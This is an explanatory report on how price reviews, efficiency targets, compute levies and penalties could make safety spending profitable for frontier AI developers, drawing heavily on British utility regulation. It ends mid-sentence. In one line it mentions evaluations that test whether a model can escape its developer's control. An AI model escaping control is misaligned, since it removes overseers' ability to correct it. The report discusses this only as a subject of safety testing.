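# Regulatory incentives for safety investment by frontier AI developers: price reviews, efficiency targets and compute levies

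## Why AI developers may spend too little on safety

A regulatory incentive is a price, charge, reward or penalty that a public authority uses to make it profitable for a company to do what the public wants. Governments have long used such incentives to hold down water and electricity bills and to cut pollution. Some economists and lawyers now propose using them to make safety investment profitable for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Safety investment here means the money, staff time or computing power that a developer spends to reduce the chance or size of harm from its models.

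The case for regulatory incentives starts from the claim that, without them, developers spend less on safety than would be good for everyone. This claim is plausible for some kinds of harm and rather weak for others.

### Developers and their safety work

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts five to ten frontier AI developers in the United States and puts the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Well-known developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

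The frontier is harder to define. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) apply the term to models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, such as enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon. They concede that this definition is too imprecise for a statute. Legislators have therefore used compute, the computing power that developers use to train, study or run models. Compute is usually measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations, and several laws and bills set their threshold at 10^26 FLOPs in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but was almost certainly below the threshold.

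Safety investment takes several forms. Evaluations test whether a model can do dangerous things or escape its developer's control. Alignment research aims to make a model behave as its developer intends. Security work protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Monitoring continues after release, because users find abilities that the tests missed. Delaying a release is also an investment, because a developer that holds a model back until testing is finished loses sales.

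Some safety work pays for itself without regulation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of hallucination, the tendency of language models to present invented claims as fact. Customers avoid using an unreliable model for important work, so a developer that fixes the problem wins business. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, expects competition to produce a good deal of safety investment against frequent accidents that hurt the customer. He worries more about rare catastrophes, which also motivate most proposals for incentives.

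### Harm that falls on outsiders

An externality is a cost or benefit of a firm's action that falls on others and so is missing from the firm's own accounts. Suppose a security measure costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a $50 billion accident by 0.1 percentage points. It reduces expected harm by 0.001 × $50 billion, or $50 million, which is five times its cost. But if courts could collect no more than $5 billion from the developer, the measure would be worth only $5 million to it. The developer would therefore decline to spend the $10 million, and outsiders would go without $45 million of protection.

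Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it has too little money to pay for the harm it might do. Trout asks which developers would be judgment-proof against a claim of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover. He finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, while many of the startups plausibly could not. His accounts date from 2025 and the leading startups have grown a great deal since, so fewer of them would probably be bankrupted by such a claim now. Even a solvent developer may not pay for all the harm it causes, because victims may be unable to prove which model harmed them and a disaster could exceed any company's assets. A single accident on the scale of Three Mile Island, the American nuclear accident of 1979, would also hurt careful rivals by damaging the reputation of the whole industry.

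The textbook remedy is a Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, which equals the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others. In the example, the developer would owe $45 million for each 0.1 percentage points of accident risk, because that is the expected harm to outsiders. The $10 million security measure would then save the developer both the tax and $5 million of its own expected losses, so the developer would buy it. But setting the tax requires knowing how much the measure reduces the risk (0.1 percentage points here) and how much harm an accident would do ($50 billion), and nobody knows either figure for catastrophes that have never happened.

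### Findings that rivals use for free

AI developers may spend too little on safety research because they can copy each other's results without sharing the cost. Suppose a $30 million research project would spare each of five developers $10 million in expected losses, or $50 million in all. No developer would fund it alone, since it would spend $30 million to gain $10 million. If all five split the cost, each would pay $6 million and come out $4 million ahead. But each would do better still by letting the other four pay, since it would then get the full $10 million benefit at no cost.

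Economists call the copied benefit a spillover, and Trout cites their finding that spillovers are more common for intangible assets, such as algorithms, than for physical ones. He expects the shortage to be worst in exploratory work, where the cost comes early and the result is uncertain. Developers have put much effort into refining established methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers are used to train it further. They have a commercial reason to do so, because the method also improves the product. Searching for an entirely new and safer way to build models offers no such quick return.

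Even a perfect Pigouvian tax on accidents would not close this gap. The tax makes a developer account for the harm from its own models, but the developer would still ignore the $40 million that the project is worth to the other four developers. The usual remedy is public funding for research.

### Safety that buyers and regulators cannot see

Customers might pay more for a safer model if they could recognise one. Suppose they would pay an extra $30 a year, and the added safety costs the developer $20 per customer. Both sides would gain. But every developer claims to be careful, and buyers cannot check. If buyers believe that half the claims are true, they will pay $15 extra for any model. A careful developer then loses $5 on each customer, while a careless one gains $15. Careful developers stop spending on the extra safety, buyers learn that the claims mean little, and eventually they no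 longer pay extra.

This applies to dangers that customers care about. For harm to strangers they may not offer the $30 in the first place.

Regulators see only somewhat more than customers do. Anderljung and colleagues point out that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and go undetected, and Ball and Ramakrishnan describe continuing disagreement about how to measure dangerous properties and which of them would be alarming. Often the developer doesn't know how dangerous its model is either. AI evaluators don't yet have a settled theory of failure like the one bridge inspectors rely on.

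Racing, in which arriving earlier than rivals raises a developer's reward, adds a fourth cause to these.

Nobody has measured the size of the shortfall in safety spending, and Trout's evidence for it is indirect. He cites press reports that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband its team for controlling future superhuman systems. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority or much more. Fewer chose "much more" when the question gave biased decisions as an example of what safety research covers, and he takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks in particular are neglected. The survey is weak support for a claim about company budgets, because respondents were judging priorities in general and researchers seldom say that research deserves less priority.

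### What the regulator does not know

Most experience with incentive regulation comes from natural monopolies, markets that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Water supply is the standard example, since laying a second set of pipes under the same street would be wasteful. A regulator limits the water company's prices because it has no rivals to keep them down. The very high one-off cost of training an AI model also favours big firms, but several developers each pay that cost and compete for the same customers.

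The regulator of a water company faces two information problems that also apply to AI. One is hidden costs, which economists call adverse selection. Suppose a new filter costs either $80 million or $100 million, and only the company knows which. The company will claim $100 million either way. If the regulator allows $100 million, it may overpay by $20 million, but if it allows $80 million, a company whose filter really costs $100 million may be unable to build it.

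The other problem is hidden effort, or moral hazard. If the regulator refunds whatever the company spends, the company has no reason to look for a cheaper way, and the regulator can see how much it spent but not how hard it tried to keep costs down. The term "moral hazard" comes from insurance, where people with cover may take less care.

With AI developers, hidden effort may be the worse of the two problems. A regulator can see from a company's accounts that it spent $100 million on evaluations, but can't easily tell whether the staff were trying to find faults or to get a clean result. Trout adds that safety work is difficult to separate from improvements in product quality, so a reward for "safety spending" could pay for work that the developer had planned anyway.

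### Where a regulator can act

A regulator can attach an incentive at five points, from the price of the product to the harm it finally does.

| Point of action | Instrument |
|---|---|
| Price | A periodic price review fixes for some years what a firm may charge, and the firm keeps part of what it saves in that time. |
| Input | A compute levy is a charge that rises with the amount of compute a developer buys, owns or uses. |
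| Spending | A minimum requirement obliges a developer to put a set sum or share into safety, and a refund returns money to developers that do. |
| Measured result | A reward, permit or risk ceiling depends on how a model performs in tests of its dangers. |
| Realised harm | Fines and liability make the developer pay after an accident, and compulsory insurance makes it pay for the risk in advance. |

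No point on the list is both easy to measure and close to what matters. Counting a developer's chips is easier than measuring how careful it is, but the number of chips is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Realised harm is what the public wants to avoid, but catastrophes happen too rarely, and penalties for them come too late, for developers to learn much from those penalties.

### What binds developers at the end of 2026

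Current and forthcoming rules mostly require developers to publish and report information. The United States has no federal statute that does this, and Tam's *United States*, a November 2026 overview, describes voluntary safeguards and bills that Congress has not passed. Since January 2026, a Californian law has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations must report incidents within 72 hours, or 24 in some cases, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and register with the state. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of a registered company's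 annual revenue, and up to $3 million for later ones. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits from 2028. In the European Union, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training content since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Article 55 of the Act also requires providers of models it classifies as posing systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Australia announced mandatory duties on 10 November, but Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, does not expect the legislation until early 2027.

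These laws mainly help outsiders see what developers are doing. None of them sets how much a developer must spend on safety or caps what it may charge for its models, though some other country could have a price control.

No compute levy with a safety purpose is known in any jurisdiction. Many AI taxes are under discussion, but they have other aims. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) presents its options as ways to raise revenue, make data centres bear the costs they impose on communities, discourage layoffs and speculative investment, and check corporate power. A bill in Congress would tax tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, and spend the money on housing, infrastructure and care for children and the elderly, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden's draft tax on the gross revenue of data centres still has no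 rate, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), an American research group, comes closer to Pigou's idea of taxing harms. It lists the specific harms of AI as one of three things that Congress could use its taxing power to address, but does not recommend a tax.

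## How a periodic price review works

Since the 1980s, British regulators have run periodic price reviews for companies that supply water, gas, electricity and airport services. Each review sets what a company may charge for the next few years.

### One cycle, from business plan to appeal

Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, recently reviewed the companies that run gas networks and high-voltage electricity lines. According to Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations Overview Document* (2025), the companies submitted business plans in December 2024, and Ofgem published draft decisions on 1 July 2025 and final ones on 4 December. The new terms run from April 2026 to March 2031. Setting these five-year terms took about a year, not counting the time spent on writing the plans or on appeals.

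A business plan states what the company intends to deliver and how much money it needs. The regulator checks it against its own estimate of what an efficient company would spend, which it builds partly by comparing companies with one another. It then adds up what the company may collect from customers in a year:

allowed revenue = operating cost + depreciation + (cost of capital × regulated asset base)

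Operating cost covers day-to-day expenses such as wages and repairs. The regulated asset base is the regulator's running total of the money investors have put into the business and not yet got back. Depreciation pays back part of that total each year, and the cost of capital is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require on the rest.

Suppose a water company needs £150 million a year for operations and £50 million for depreciation, and has an asset base of £1,000 million and a cost of capital of 5%. Its allowed revenue is 150 + 50 + 5% of 1,000, or £250 million a year. If it builds a £100 million treatment works that will last 20 years, customers pay for it gradually, through an extra £5 million a year in depreciation and a return on capital that starts at £5 million a year.

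The regulator turns this revenue into a limit on prices. In the original British form, prices could grow each year by RPI − X, where RPI is inflation measured by the retail price index and X is the efficiency target. With inflation at 4% and X at 3%, prices could rise by 1%. The regulator sets X so that expected sales bring in the allowed revenue, which means X can be negative when a company has a lot to build. When the government privatised ten regional water authorities in 1989, it let them raise prices by 3% to 7% a year on top of inflation for the first five years, according to Littlechild (2024), in *Incentive Regulation from the Inside*. Stephen Littlechild, the economist who proposed the formula, ran Britain's electricity regulator from 1989 to 1998.

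Suppose the water company cuts its operating cost to £130 million. Its allowance is still £150 million, so it has £20 million left over. At a sharing rate of 50%, it keeps £10 million and customers get the other £10 million. If it had overspent by £20 million, it would have borne £10 million of that. *Adaptive regulation, market risk and the cost of capital* (Grout and Zalewska, 2019) explains that early price caps had no sharing, so the company kept the full benefit of a saving until the next review.

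At the next review, the regulator sees that the company can operate on £130 million and resets the baseline to that figure. If nothing else has changed, allowed revenue falls to £230 million and customers receive the whole saving from then on. Until the review, customers pay for the company's temporary profit, and in return they find out that it can operate on £130 million.

A company that thinks the terms are too tight can appeal to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). No transmission company appealed against the latest energy review, according to GEMA, Ofgem's governing body, but five gas distribution companies did, mainly over Ofgem's assumption about productivity. Ofgem had assumed that even the most efficient company could raise its productivity by 1% a year, for example by adopting new technology, and had reduced cost allowances to match. ABC Money's *CMA issues summary of final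 gas network appeal decisions* (2026) reports that the companies wanted 0.5%. Compounded over five years, the difference comes to about 1.5% of the allowances it applies to. The companies said Ofgem had treated them as unaffected by the wider slowdown in British productivity. Citizens Advice, which represents household customers, said even 1% was too easy a target.

In August the CMA's *Summary of provisional determinations* (2026) found Ofgem "not wrong" on any of the grounds. The CMA issued its final determinations on 29 October, nearly eight months after the companies applied (CMA, *Energy licence modification appeals 2026*). Such disputes recur because nobody can observe future productivity. Cadent, one of the five companies, had also contested its efficiency target in the previous round (CMA, *Energy appeals Summary of final determination*, 2021).

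Appeals may now become easier to win. In a case from that previous round, the High Court said in 2026 that an appellant need only offer an approach "materially" better than the regulator's. The CMA had been looking for a "clearly superior" one, according to Mondaq's *High Court Provides Valuable Guidance On Correct Test*. The judge still dismissed the claim, so the remark didn't decide the case.

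### What rate-of-return regulation gets wrong

In the second half of the twentieth century, American regulators mostly used rate-of-return regulation instead, under which a company recovers its costs from customers and earns a set percentage on its assets. The company has little reason to economise, because its prices fall when its costs do. It may also have a reason to buy more equipment than it needs, as the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962.

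Suppose a company can raise capital at 5% and the regulator allows it to earn 7%. A £100 million machine would save £4 million a year in wages. Leaving depreciation aside, the machine costs £5 million a year to finance, so buying it wastes £1 million a year. But the regulator lets the company add £7 million a year to its charges for the return on the machine, and the company has to subtract only the £4 million it saves in wages. Customers pay £3 million a year more, of which £2 million is extra profit for shareholders and £1 million is waste.

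Averch and Johnson derived the general result for a monopoly that maximises profit while its return on capital may not exceed a limit *s*, which is higher than its true cost of capital *r*. Without the limit, the firm would buy capital until the last unit added exactly *r* to its yearly revenue. With the limit, it goes on buying until the last unit adds only

r − λ(s − r) / (1 − λ)

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the extra profit the firm would make if the regulator let it earn £1 more. This expression is smaller than *r*. The firm therefore behaves as if capital were cheaper than it is, and uses too much of it relative to labour. The result depends on *s* being above *r*. If the regulator sets the return below the cost of capital, investors lose on every new asset and the firm builds too little.

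Helm (2009) notes in *Utility regulation, the RAB and the cost of capital* that American utilities' strong legal protection gave them an incentive to over-invest, which critics call gold-plating. The utilities also tended to be inefficient. A scheme that repaid AI developers' safety spending plus a margin would give them the same incentive to choose more expensive methods.

The British government nearly adopted a version of this method when it privatised the telephone company BT. Officials proposed a minimum and a maximum rate of return, and the Prime Minister's economic adviser proposed a levy on profits. A minister asked Littlechild to judge between the proposals, but he liked neither. He took his alternative from an abandoned plan for a BT bond, under which BT would have kept its price rises at least two percentage points below inflation. He meant this alternative as a temporary measure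 until competition arrived.

Littlechild wanted to keep the regulator away from forecasts and profit calculations, and he expected the government and BT to agree on X in a few weeks, but they took about 15 months. At one point the Treasury wanted 3% to 5%, or perhaps as much as 7.5%, while BT wanted zero or at most 1%. They settled on 3%. Regulators returned to the calculations anyway when the first caps expired and they needed some basis for new ones. Helm says it became apparent only then that they would have to value the companies' assets, and he calls the regulated asset base an afterthought.

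A modern price review uses much the same inputs as rate-of-return regulation, but the regulator fixes the figures in advance and, for a set number of years, leaves the company with some of the difference between those figures and the actual ones.

### The ratchet effect and commitment

The reset gives customers their share of a saving, but it also weakens the company's reason to look for one. If the water company that keeps £10 million a year of a £20 million saving cuts its costs at the start of a five-year period, it earns £50 million before the reset. If it makes the same cut at the start of the fifth year, it earns only £10 million. It would do better to wait a year, until the regulator has fixed the next baseline at £150 million, because it can then earn the full £50 million in the new period.

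Economists call this the ratchet effect. A firm holds back when it expects good results to tighten its next target. One partial remedy is to let the company keep its share of each saving for five years after making it. The cut is then worth £50 million whenever it happens, so the company gains nothing by waiting.

The same problem affected investment. According to Helm, electricity distributors spent about half as much on capital projects as regulators had expected in the first period after privatisation. At the reset, regulators added only the lower of actual and efficient spending to the asset base. Helm argues that this biased capital programmes towards short-term projects, because a company could profit from a cheaper project only until the next review.

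All these calculations assume that the regulator keeps its promise not to take the £10 million back as soon as the company has earned it. If it breaks that promise, managers will stop looking for savings. Littlechild found the promise hard to keep when he reset the price caps of twelve electricity distributors in England and Wales and two in Scotland between 1993 and 1995. He proposed unprecedented price cuts, but the press thought that the companies had already made excess profits and that he should have stepped in sooner. Several newspapers called for his resignation, and he eventually reopened his review and tightened the caps. After the 1997 election, the Labour government imposed a windfall tax on utilities to recover past profits.

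Commitment matters even more for long-lived assets. Before a company builds a reservoir, the regulator promises a price that will cover its full cost. Once the reservoir exists, the company will keep supplying water even if the price covers only its running costs, so politicians who want lower bills are tempted to break the promise. Economists call this time inconsistency. Investors who expect the promise to be broken will demand a higher return or refuse to invest. Helm regards the asset base as Britain's main protection against this problem, because it records what customers owe. The asset base is backed by regulators' legal duty to ensure that companies can finance their functions.

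Investors may be less nervous than this argument implies. Grout and Zalewska examined four episodes, among them the early years of the 1997 government and a redesign of energy price controls. They compared the return shareholders required from the affected companies with the return required from similar companies elsewhere, and found that regulatory change made little difference. They suggest this was partly because investors could see where regulation was heading, even when they didn't know its exact form. That is encouraging for regulators who need to change course. But the study is about the cost of raising money, and a windfall tax might discourage managers from cutting costs without affecting that cost.

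A five-year promise would be especially hard to keep in AI. Ofgem's previous price control began in April 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If a regulator had fixed an AI developer's safety budget then, it would have had to either reopen the budget or enforce a figure that no longer made sense.

### Paying a firm that knows more than the regulator

In work that began in the 1980s, the French economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled hidden costs and hidden effort together. In their model, a firm's cost is C = β − e, where β is its cost without any effort to economise and e is the reduction it achieves by effort. The regulator sees C but not β or e. Laffont and Tirole showed that the harder the regulator makes firms try, the more profit it has to leave to those with a low β.

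Suppose a company is equally likely to be low-cost or high-cost. Without any effort to cut costs, a low-cost company spends £140 million a year and a high-cost one £160 million. Either can cut costs, but cutting them causes trouble for its managers that doesn't appear in the accounts. A £10 million cut causes trouble worth £2.5 million, and a £20 million cut causes £10 million worth, because managers make the easiest savings first.

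If the regulator refunds all costs, nobody bothers to cut anything. Customers pay £140 million or £160 million, and £150 million on average.

If the regulator sets one fixed price and lets the company keep every saving, both kinds of company cut their costs by £20 million. The high-cost company spends £140 million and bears £10 million of trouble, so it needs a price of £150 million to break even. The low-cost company spends £120 million and bears the same trouble, so at that price it makes a profit of £20 million. Economists call this profit an information rent, because the company earns it only when the regulator can't tell which kind it is. Customers still pay £150 million, and the rent takes up the entire gain from the extra effort.

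The regulator can do better by offering a choice. A company may take a fixed price of £140 million and keep all it saves, or an allowance of £155 million with a sharing rate of 50%.

The high-cost company takes the sharing contract. It cuts only £10 million, because it would keep just 50p of the next £1 saved, and saving it would cause more than 50p of trouble. It spends £150 million, which is £5 million less than the allowance, and keeps half the difference, just enough to cover its trouble. On the fixed price it would have lost £10 million.

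The low-cost company makes £10 million on either contract, so the regulator only has to add a token sum to the fixed price for the company to prefer the fixed-price contract. By choosing it, the company reveals that its costs are low.

| Contract (£ million) | Paid to a low-cost firm | Paid to a high-cost firm | Average payment | Low-cost firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All costs refunded | 140 | 160 | 150 | 0 |
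| One fixed price | 150 | 150 | 150 | 20 |
| 50% sharing for everyone | 142.5 | 152.5 | 147.5 | 10 |
| Choice of fixed price or sharing | 140 | 152.5 | 146.25 | 10 |

The choice saves customers £3.75 million on average compared with a single fixed price, but the high-cost company cuts its costs by less than it could. Laffont and Tirole found the same pattern with many kinds of firm. The most efficient firm should keep all of its savings, and the others should face weaker incentives, because strong incentives for a less efficient firm would raise the profit that more efficient firms could make by imitating it.

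The regulator needs a fair idea of the range of possible costs to design such a menu, and companies need to trust the regulator. A low-cost company that takes the fixed price reveals that its costs are low. If it expects the regulator to respond by offering £130 million next time, it may instead choose the option meant for high-cost companies. The ratchet effect can therefore stop the menu from separating low-cost companies from high-cost ones.

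First Economics' *A Review of Recent UK Price Review Innovations* (2015) describes a menu of this kind that Ofgem used. Ofgem expressed each company's planned spending as a percentage of its own estimate. That percentage determined the company's allowance, its sharing rate and an upfront reward or deduction. The allowance was normally a quarter of the way from Ofgem's figure to the company's, so a plan at 115% would get an allowance of 103.75%. Ofgem chose the numbers so that each company did best by declaring what it really expected to spend. A company that expected to spend 115% would have a payoff of −6.7 if it said so, and −6.8 or −7.0 if it gave one of the other figures that First Economics compares.

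The reward for honesty was rather small, at least compared with modest exaggeration. Companies asked for around 110 on average, against Ofgem's estimate of 100, but this doesn't show whether they were telling the truth. The arithmetic also works only if the company can't influence Ofgem's estimate. If inflating its plan persuades Ofgem to raise that estimate, the company may gain more than it loses on the menu.

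### From RPI − X to RIIO

RPI − X worked best when companies already had their networks and mainly needed to run them more cheaply. In 2008, after two decades of RPI − X, Ofgem began a review that led to a new framework called RIIO ("Revenue = Incentives + Innovation + Outputs"). Companies now earn part of their revenue by meeting targets for what they deliver and by innovating. Ofgem kept the periodic review but at first lengthened the fixed period to eight years, to give companies more time to profit from long-term improvements. Grout and Zalewska report that eight years came to be seen as too long, and later controls have lasted five.

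RIIO also combines operating and capital spending into one allowance, called "totex" (total expenditure). A company therefore keeps the same share of any saving whether it repairs an old pipe or replaces it. This is meant to remove the preference for new assets that Averch and Johnson described.

Ofgem also tried to improve companies' business plans, which companies had sometimes treated as opening bids, according to First Economics. For the electricity distribution review that ended in 2014, Ofgem offered companies with good plans an early settlement, extra revenue worth 2.5% of totex and a 70% sharing rate. Only Western Power Distribution qualified, and it received its settlement in February 2014, nine months before the others.

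In the latest review Ofgem authorised £17.8 billion for gas networks and £10.3 billion for electricity transmission. It will take back money that companies don't use, according to The Construction Index's *Energy grid work worth £28bn over next five years*. This deals with a weakness of simple caps, under which a company that delays a project can pass off the unspent money as a saving. But Ofgem must then judge whether a company has become more efficient or has just done less.

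Each of these repairs gave regulators more to do. *Regulation is king*, by Rajan and Ballance, reports that Ofgem's staff grew from 300 in 2001–02 to 1,800, and that staff at Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, grew from 219 to 322. They see a "pursuit of illusory precision" in this growth. Ballance has an interest here as a senior executive at Cadent, and Ofgem has taken on many tasks besides price reviews since 2001. Still, experts now spend months arguing over even a half-point difference in assumed productivity.

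### Underinvestment and reform in water

Ofwat's latest review, published in December 2024, let average bills rise by £157, or 36%, over five years. Five of the sixteen companies said this was not enough to meet their obligations and asked the CMA to make a new decision. In March 2026 the CMA allowed them an average of 2.2% more than Ofwat had, nearly half of it because of market movements, according to its *Final decision on disputed price controls for 5 water companies*. Southern Water, for example, had asked for an average bill of £710. Ofwat had allowed £620, and the CMA raised this to £641.

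Oxera's *Depiction of CMA PR24 water redeterminations* reports that the five companies got £463 million, 17% of the extra revenue they had requested. Their allowed return rose from 4.03% to 4.20%, which would be worth £1.7 million a year on an asset base of £1 billion. Ofwat spends four years on a price review and the CMA may take up to another twelve months, so the process can last five years, as long as the period for which it sets prices.

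Few people think price reviews have worked well in the water industry. Water companies discharged sewage into rivers and seas more than 300,000 times in 2023, and the National Audit Office found that Ofwat had only limited insight into the condition of the companies' assets, according to Rajan and Ballance. In *Delivering the System Plans* (2023), Helm blames five-year price caps for the neglect of the medium and long term. A company that skips maintenance saves money at once, while a neglected pipe may not burst until several reviews later. He adds that some companies lack even basic data about their pipes and sewers.

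Price caps are probably only part of the explanation. Littlechild says British utilities were also short of investment under public ownership. Helm's earlier paper also criticises how regulators set the allowed return. They used an average of the costs of debt and shareholders' money, so a company could profit by replacing shareholders' money with cheaper debt. According to The Independent's *Water companies to undergo ‘MOTs’*, regulators have faced intense criticism for letting companies borrow heavily and pay dividends while their infrastructure decayed.

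Grout and Zalewska find it hard to dispute Citizens Advice's argument that regulators allowed higher prices than necessary because they were anxious to avoid underinvestment. If a company may keep what it doesn't spend, customers can overpay and still end up with neglected pipes. A regulator that gave an AI developer an allowance for safety work would face the same problem.

The Independent Water Commission, led by Sir Jon Cunliffe, made 88 recommendations in its July 2025 report. Several would undo refinements made over the previous fifteen years. Rajan and Ballance list proposals to stop using totex, drop the rewards for good business plans, rely less on statistical cost models and reduce the number of performance targets.

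The government's January 2026 White Paper proposes to abolish Ofwat and create a single water regulator with a dedicated supervisory team for each company. It keeps the five-year price reviews but places them inside 10-year and 25-year plans, according to Mondaq's *Water Sector Reforms*. The government still wants to use price incentives, but it no longer trusts them to ensure that companies maintain their infrastructure. Companies would have to carry out regular infrastructure health checks, and the regulator would have a chief engineer for the first time in two decades.

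None of this is law yet. Parliament's Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (EFRA) Committee was still waiting for a Water Bill when it published *Reforming the water sector* (2026) on 4 November, and it wants the new framework in place by 2030. In *Water sector reform must close loopholes on pollution reporting* (2026), the committee also worries that a regulator working so closely with companies could lose its independence. Teams that know a company well enough to judge its maintenance may also adopt its views.

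Littlechild thinks his own reviews achieved significant price cuts, but that he was trying to run incentive regulation while the media demanded rate-of-return regulation. He admits he underestimated how hard it would be to set X without reference to the rate of return, or to impose the same X on different companies. He now recommends that companies negotiate the initial terms with interested parties, and that regulators then appraise results continuously and adjust more quickly.

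Quicker adjustment would help where costs are hard to predict, but it would also shorten the time a company can count on keeping its savings. Negotiation may reduce this conflict, since customers who have agreed to a bargain are less likely to call for its repeal when the company profits from it. Those customers are fairly easy to identify in water and energy, but it is much less clear who could negotiate for the strangers an AI accident might harm.

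## Efficiency targets and what they do to safety

Customers overpay if a regulator sets the efficiency target X too low. If X is too high, or the regulator looks only at costs, the company may meet the target by skipping work that nobody checks, which includes much safety work.

### How a regulator calculates X

Bargaining and imitation shaped Britain's first values of X as much as calculation did. The government privatised British Gas in 1986 at RPI − 2 and the airport operator BAA in 1987 at RPI − 1. The Department of Transport ran forecasts of BAA's finances with different values of X and reported that "a value of 1 was chosen", without explaining why. Littlechild, who sat on the panel that advised on Manchester Airport's first price cap, argued for 1 there too because BAA already had it, and the panel recommended 1.

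Regulators now usually start from past productivity, which is output divided by the inputs that produced it. If a network delivers 3% more electricity with 1% more labour, materials and equipment, its productivity has grown by about 2%.

In a competitive industry, prices rise at the rate at which input prices rise, minus productivity growth. The same is true of the economy as a whole, so general inflation already reflects the productivity growth of the average firm. If the price cap uses general inflation, X should therefore measure only how far the industry can outpace everyone else, as Brown and Sappington (2023), in *Designing Incentive Regulation in the Electricity Sector*, explain. In symbols:

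X = (industry productivity growth − economy productivity growth) − (industry input price growth − economy input price growth)

Suppose productivity grows by 2% a year in electricity networks and 1% in the economy, and the networks' input prices rise 0.4 percentage points faster than other firms'. Then X is 1 − 0.4, or 0.6%.

This target is for a company that is already efficient. The regulator sets a higher target for companies that need to catch up with the best. If a company spends £110 per customer and the best comparable company spends £100, closing half the gap in five years requires a further cut of 0.9% a year, which raises X to 1.5%.

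Before a regulator can compare companies' costs, it has to adjust for terrain, climate and customer density, because a company that serves mountain villages will have higher costs than one that serves a city, however well its managers do their jobs. Reckon's *Improvements to the regulatory framework for asset health and operational resilience* (2024), which four water companies commissioned, describes how Ofgem did this for 14 licensed electricity distributors in six ownership groups. Ofgem gave half the weight to three statistical models of total cost and half to detailed estimates for each activity, and it priced the replacement of old equipment mostly at the industry's median cost. The median is safer than the minimum because the cheapest company may have been lucky or may have done the job badly.

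A regulator could hardly repeat this exercise with five to ten AI developers that sell different products and change them every few months.

Productivity figures also leave out whatever the regulator doesn't count as output. A company that inspects its cables half as often but delivers as much electricity will appear to have become more productive, and the regulator may then raise X for the whole industry. In *Incentive regulation, productivity growth and environmental effects*, Ajayi, Anaya and Pollitt (2021) found that broadening the measure often changed annual productivity growth in Britain's electricity networks by only about 0.1%. But including improvements in the quality of distribution could change it by about 1%, twice the half-point difference between Ofgem and the gas companies in their recent appeal.

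### Why unmeasured work suffers

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the standard account of this problem in 1991. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't cover.

In their model, applied here to a regulated company, a manager divides effort between saving money (*t*₁) and safety (*t*₂). Effort has a personal cost to the manager, C(*t*₁, *t*₂). The employer can't see effort but has some indicator of each result, and pays a bonus of α₁ for each unit of measured saving and α₂ for each unit of measured safety. The manager increases both kinds of effort until one more unit costs as much as the bonus it brings:

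∂C/∂*t*₁ = α₁ and ∂C/∂*t*₂ = α₂

Now suppose the manager cares only about the total number of hours, so that C depends on *t*₁ + *t*₂. An extra hour is then the same burden on either task, so both equations can hold only if the two bonuses are equal. If the bonus for savings is larger, the manager spends every hour on savings. If nobody can measure safety, α₂ is zero, and even a small bonus for savings will lead the manager to spend no time on safety.

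Holmström and Milgrom also assume that people will do some work without a bonus, since most would rather do something than sit idle. This makes a flat salary a serious alternative to a bonus. Suppose a manager on a flat salary works 40 hours a week and, as the employer asks, spends 20 of them on savings and 20 on safety. An hour on savings is worth £100 and an hour on safety £200, so the week's work is worth £6,000. With a bonus for savings, the manager works 50 hours and spends them all on savings, which is worth £5,000. The employer gets ten more hours of work but £1,000 less value, and has to pay the bonus.

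In utility regulation, the equivalent of a flat salary is a low sharing rate, which refunds most of a company's costs. The multitask argument implies that regulators gave up some safety when they moved away from refunds, unless they strengthened the incentive for safety at the same time. It also explains why a poor measure of safety doesn't solve the problem. If the indicator depends largely on luck, a large bonus tied to it exposes managers to a lot of risk, and they will want to be compensated for it. The employer will do better with a small safety bonus, and must then keep the bonus for savings small too.

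All this depends on the two tasks competing for the manager's time. Some maintenance prevents both accidents and expensive breakdowns, and in those cases a stronger incentive to avoid breakdowns also improves safety. A company could also avoid the conflict by giving safety to a separate unit whose budget doesn't count towards the cost target, though the company's directors would still set that budget.

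### The penalty that stops a harmful cut

Suppose a company can cut £10 million of safety spending. At a sharing rate of 50%, it keeps £5 million and its customers get the rest. The cut increases the expected harm to the company by £2 million and to others by £20 million.

| £ million | Share of saving | Added expected harm | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 5 | −2 | 3 |
| Customers, through lower bills | 5 | 0 | 5 |
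| People who bear the risk | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| Society | 10 | −22 | −12 |

The company gains £3 million and society loses £12 million. To prevent the cut, the regulator needs a penalty P that outweighs the company's gain:

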